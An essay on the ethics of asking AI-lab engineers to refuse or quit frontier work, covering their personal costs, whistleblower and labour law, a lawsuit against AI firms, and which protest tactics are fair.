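Philosophers disagree about why a stranger's request gives someone a reason to act. Lewis thinks it does so only if she values the person asking, which she is free not to do. On his view, campaigners who insult engineers undermine their own request. Mossé thinks requests draw on general duties to help others, which normally let people choose whom to help and when. Someone who sees a lost stranger in the subway can decide to help the next one instead, but once the stranger asks her for help, she needs a particular reason to refuse.

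This account has a limit. Asking a stranger to risk their life or devote their career to humanitarian work need not give them a new reason to do it, because such sacrifices go beyond any duty. If leaving a frontier lab is a sacrifice of that kind, asking an engineer to leave gives her no reason she didn't already have.

### Is stopping a duty?

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. Whether refusal is supererogatory depends largely on whether the engineer would be helping people or ceasing to harm them. Having to make a large sacrifice often excuses someone from helping, but it rarely excuses harming others. Olle Häggström's taxi driver, for example, couldn't justify jumping the raised bridge by pointing to a high fare.

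An engineer who thinks her work imposes a serious and unjustified risk on everyone therefore has a duty to stop, even if she would lose a lot by it. A colleague who has looked carefully at the evidence and thinks the risk is tiny has no such duty. How much each would lose by stopping still affects how much blame each deserves for continuing.

An engineer who doubts that leaving would change much may still have reason to leave, because the stakes are so large that even a small effect can outweigh a large personal loss. In the earlier example, a researcher leaves a field of 1,000 and isn't replaced. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent, her departure saves about 135,000 expected lives on balance. If leaving cost her $2 million, she would pay about $15 for each expected life saved. Even if replacements cancelled nine-tenths of the effect, she would pay about $150, while the most effective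 charities spend several thousand dollars to save a life.

If the starting risk were 1 percent, the same departure would cause more deaths than it prevented. So the engineer's best excuse for not leaving is that she is unsure whether delay does good or harm, or believes she can do more good by staying. Money is a poor excuse for someone who accepts the higher risk estimate.

Many ethicists think morality can't require people to sacrifice everything, however much good it would do. That limit is a stronger reason against asking an engineer to give up her livelihood than against asking her to give up wealth. She can also often stop with less sacrifice than resigning would involve, for example by moving from pretraining to security. A worried pretraining researcher who could easily transfer has a duty to do at least that. Resigning in public is a larger step, and it is probably more than duty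 requires of someone whose work barely affects the models.

### What refusal can cost

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after a certain time. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest. He left after four months and got none, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, because he could no longer gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

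An engineer who stays always has more shares about to vest. Suppose she receives $4 million in shares over four years, in equal monthly portions. If she leaves after a year, she gives up $3 million, or $6 million if the share price has doubled by then. Leaving costs her more when investors expect the lab to do well, which may be when its models are becoming more dangerous.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked money he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he had to either sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Unlike Coxon's loss, which was the price of leaving early, OpenAI's terms penalized criticism. That is harder to defend, because it keeps information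 from the public and the company gets only silence for the money.

Employees who stay and object can also lose their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove such a firing was retaliation, so coworkers may decide for themselves why it happened. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel.

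For foreign engineers, a visa can matter more than shares. Many technology workers in the United States hold H-1B visas, and they generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Asking engineers to resign therefore asks much more of a visa holder, who could lose her home and her children's place at school, than of a citizen who would lose some savings.

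### What the law protects

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the conduct that worried them wasn't illegal yet. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk, let staff report concerns anonymously, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. The letter put pressure on the labs but didn't give employees a legal right to speak out.

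California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who make safety disclosures, but only about "catastrophic" risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer who notices something frightening may not qualify, although she could be the first to see it.

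Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a broader federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that a company has failed to address properly. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that whistleblowers would have to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

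A whistleblower who won a case under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for legal costs. She could go to court if the Labor Department hadn't decided her complaint within 180 days. No contract could take these rights away, which matters because companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from telling even Congress what they know, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

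But the bill protects only reports made to officials, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who have the authority to act. It doesn't mention journalists or the public, so it wouldn't cover a thread like Coxon's. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August, Congress had not passed either version.

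None of these measures protects an engineer who refuses to do dangerous but lawful work. Under the federal bill, a company couldn't fire her for telling her manager that a training run was dangerous, but it could fire her for refusing to start the run, as long as the refusal was the real reason.

| Law or code | Reporting danger | Refusing the work |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks | No protection |
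| Federal AI whistleblower bill | Would protect reports to officials, Congress and managers | No protection |
| California Labor Code | Protects reports of lawbreaking | Protects refusal only if the work would break the law |
| Federal labour law | Protects staff who act together over pay and working conditions | Protects many strikes over those issues, but generally not refusal of selected tasks |
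| Workplace safety law | Protects reports of hazards at work | Protects refusal in narrow cases of imminent danger to the worker |
| ACM and IEEE codes | Members should disclose dangers | Some support, but no legal force |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act adds some protection for employees of listed companies, but only if they report securities violations or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An engineer might qualify if she reported that her company had misled investors about the safety of its models, but she wouldn't if she reported only that the models were dangerous.

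American labour law gives limited protection to engineers who strike against building superintelligence. Employees have the right to act together over their working conditions even without a union, but supervisors don't, and a protest about what a product will do to the public may fall outside that right. An employer can permanently replace workers who strike for better pay or conditions. Staying at work on full salary and refusing only capabilities research is the mildest form of collective refusal, but it is one of the riskiest legally because it is generally a partial strike, which the law doesn't protect.

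Professional codes come closer to supporting refusal. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tells its members to report signs of risk that might cause harm, and to consider whistleblowing if their leaders don't act. It adds that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. The engineering association IEEE asks members to put public safety first and promptly disclose dangers. But engineers don't need a licence from either body to train a model, so an employer can ignore both codes. The codes give an engineer a respectable argument for refusing, but they do little to protect her income.

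A New Jersey case from 1980 shows how a court may treat that argument. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, opposed developing a medicine for children that contained saccharin, a sweetener then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company took her off the project, and sued. The state's supreme court held that companies may not fire professionals for refusing to violate a clear public policy, but it found no such policy here and ruled against her. It feared chaos if individual researchers could decide, according to conscience, whether a project continued.

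Yet American law does protect some conscientious refusals. A truck driver may refuse to drive a vehicle if she reasonably fears its condition will seriously injure her or the public, provided she has asked her employer to fix it and the employer hasn't. Congress could add a similar clause to the AI bill. It would have to decide what makes an engineer's fear reasonable when experts disagree about the risk, but it could start with clearer cases, such as a training run that violates the company's published safety rules.

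### Should engineers pay for a public decision?

The objection to asking engineers to stop is that companies and governments created the race and can end it, while the engineers who refuse on grounds of conscience bear the consequences personally. If a law stops all the labs at once, every engineer's shares may fall in value, but no engineer has to risk her visa by refusing to work without knowing whether her colleagues will join her, and she isn't replaced by someone less careful.

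Requests can make this unfairness worse. In Mossé's example, students bring their emotional problems mainly to female teachers. Each request may be reasonable, but together they give some people more than their share of the work. Campaigners similarly have the most reason to approach people who already worry about AI. Anthropic's employees, for instance, were far more likely than Google's to sign the July 2026 letter on pacing. A campaign that succeeded mainly with people like the signers would burden conscientious engineers most and remove more cautious people from some labs than from others.

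Some campaigners have targeted the companies instead. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). They object that no other industry is allowed to treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable" (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

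The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. It also quotes the companies' executives on the danger. By 13 November, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

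A court order would answer two complaints that engineers and labs make about acting alone. It would bind all five companies, so none would fall behind the others by obeying, and obeying a court wouldn't be an illegal agreement between competitors. If the court found that building superintelligence broke California law, an engineer who refused to take part could also argue that the state's Labor Code already protected her.

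The suit faces serious obstacles, though. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the defendants. Nonprofits can sometimes do so by showing that they diverted staff time to the problem. A judge may also hesitate to use consumer law to settle a question that Congress has left open, and a California court has no power over labs in China. The Alliance for Secure AI asked the judge for a freeze only two months after withholding support from the Sanders bill.

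Congress could do this with more authority. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so employees should check whether the final version preserves California's protections. Swenson notes that Congress has not yet regulated AI but may do so after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

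The best reply to the unfairness objection is that rare skills and knowledge bring special duties. If a passenger collapses on a plane, the only doctor on board has a duty to help that the other passengers don't, even though she didn't cause the emergency. Frontier engineers see dangerous behaviour in unreleased models before regulators do, and few other people can explain it. Unlike the doctor, they also chose and profited from the work that produces the danger.

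An engineer's knowledge supports a duty to warn more clearly than it supports a duty to quit. Legislators can't regulate a danger they don't know about, so an engineer who testifies honestly helps governments take over the decision she shouldn't have to make. Her skill supports a duty not to use it for a seriously dangerous purpose. That duty falls most heavily on people a lab would struggle to replace, such as the leaders of its pretraining team.

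Fairness also requires asking powerful people first. A chief executive can delay a training run with one decision and may already be very rich. A junior engineer on a visa can delay it by hours at most and might lose her job and her right to stay in the country. It is reasonable to ask her to answer honestly when an inspector calls, but not to tell her to resign while saying nothing to the executive who approved the run.

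### What the asker owes

An honest request to quit includes what quitting would probably achieve. *Do you work at an AI lab? Please quit* does not include this. A fairer appeal would explain that one departure may delay progress by a few hours, that a replacement may cancel much of that delay, and that the person asking still thinks quitting is worthwhile. It would also acknowledge that people with the same evidence disagree about the risk. An engineer who later discovers that an appeal was exaggerated has good reason to ignore the next one, even if it is better.

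People who ask engineers to stop should also look for ways to share the burden. Soares and *Please quit* both pointed readers towards other work, which helps, but money would help more. More than 50,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. If each gave $1,000, the $50 million could pay 100 engineers $500,000 each for a year. If those 100 were a tenth of the field and employers replaced half of them, a year's progress would take about a week longer.

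These figures are invented, and the signers might find better uses for $50 million, such as lobbying for a law. But the exercise gives people who call for mass resignations an idea of the cost, and of how little most of them have offered to pay. If a fund paid only people who resigned publicly, critics could say that campaigners had bought their testimony, much as Ben Goertzel questioned Coxon's past funding. Paying for legal advice, visa help and a few months' living costs would be harder to misrepresent, because it would protect people from hardship without rewarding a particular opinion.

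People can also lose the right to have their requests considered. Mossé describes a friend who repeatedly takes help without returning it, which may give others permission to ignore his requests. An investor who urged engineers to give up their shares while keeping his own would be in a similar position. Coxon's request to his colleagues was stronger because he had left his Anthropic shares behind, though they might fairly ask what he plans to do with his OpenAI shares.

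Engineers don't have to reconsider whether to stop every time someone asks them to. Someone with a well-founded policy of giving to charity online can walk past a collector outside a shop, and on Mossé's account the collector's request may then give them no reason to donate. An engineer could likewise decide which work she will refuse and what evidence would make her leave. Her policy has to be a good one, though, and "I'll think about it after the next release" isn't, because it only puts off the decision.

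### Which methods are fair?

Arguing with an engineer in private respects her freedom to decline and probably has the best chance of changing her mind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has warned that hostility makes AI researchers stop listening. This fits Lewis's theory, since people have little reason to do a favour for someone who has just called them murderers. Even friendly campaigners can create a similar problem by repeating one another. If a researcher hears the same slogans from everyone she meets, she may conclude that she is in a power struggle and that nobody wants to discuss the evidence with her.

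There is a little direct evidence on what persuades researchers. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine-learning researchers several introductory texts on AI risk. The researchers tended to prefer technical texts by people in their own field to more philosophical ones. The sample was tiny, and researchers who like an article may still be far from willing to give up their careers. Still, the finding suggests that a critic should discuss a particular model's behaviour before discussing the fate of humanity. It may also help explain why colleagues who had read similar warnings from outsiders for years took Coxon's words seriously.

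A technical argument carries its own risk, because a critic who wants to show why a future system would be dangerous may have to explain which ideas would make it powerful, and a listener could use them. The risk is small when the listener already works at a frontier lab and the ideas are well known. A critic with a new insight into capabilities should be more careful about where to publish it.

Open letters put more pressure on people, but signing can remain a free choice if organisers don't publish the names of people who refuse. Open letters also let employees find out how many colleagues agree. Physicists who collected signatures against "Star Wars" faced a fair complaint about pressure within departments, where a junior scientist may depend on a signer for promotion. Organisers can reduce this pressure by checking signatures privately and publishing them only once enough people have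 signed.

Protests outside an office address the whole company, and employees can walk past them. They are easiest to justify when they target a decision that executives could change. Protesting outside an engineer's home is harder to justify because it frightens her family and pressures someone who may have no say in the company's plans. Similarly, it is fair to criticise a chief executive by name for a published strategy, but posting a junior employee's photograph to shame her into leaving is not a request, because it punishes her for declining.

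Hunger strikes are harder to judge. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after about a month. None of them got what he asked for. Hassabis backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown a year later, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

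In Enoch's terms, a hunger striker makes a request but also changes the facts, much as raising the price of milk does. The company now has a reason to give in, which is to keep him alive, and that reason would be just as strong if he were wrong about superintelligence. Someone who believed that AI was about to save millions of lives could also go on hunger strike to demand that the company speed up, and the company couldn't satisfy both.

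This makes a hunger strike a poor argument, though it can show how worried the striker really is. It is easier to defend if the striker makes a modest demand of a powerful person, as Trazzi did, and stops before doing lasting damage. Aiming one at an individual engineer would be cruel, because she would have to choose between her career and a stranger's life.

Threats and violence are wrong however great the risk from AI. They take away the engineer's freedom to decide and endanger someone who may be doing safety research or looking for a way to leave. They also make it easier for a lab to treat all its critics as a security problem. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco office to stay inside after an apparent threat from a person formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group whose members had blocked the company's doors.

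Stop AI responded that it was committed to non-violence. Its members openly break minor laws and accept arrest, while PauseAI, a larger campaign group, keeps its protests legal and peaceful. Such rules can't control everyone who shares a group's fears, particularly if its leaders call engineers killers. So groups that forbid violence also need to choose their words carefully, exclude people who talk about hurting anyone, and warn the police and the lab when they think someone might become violent.
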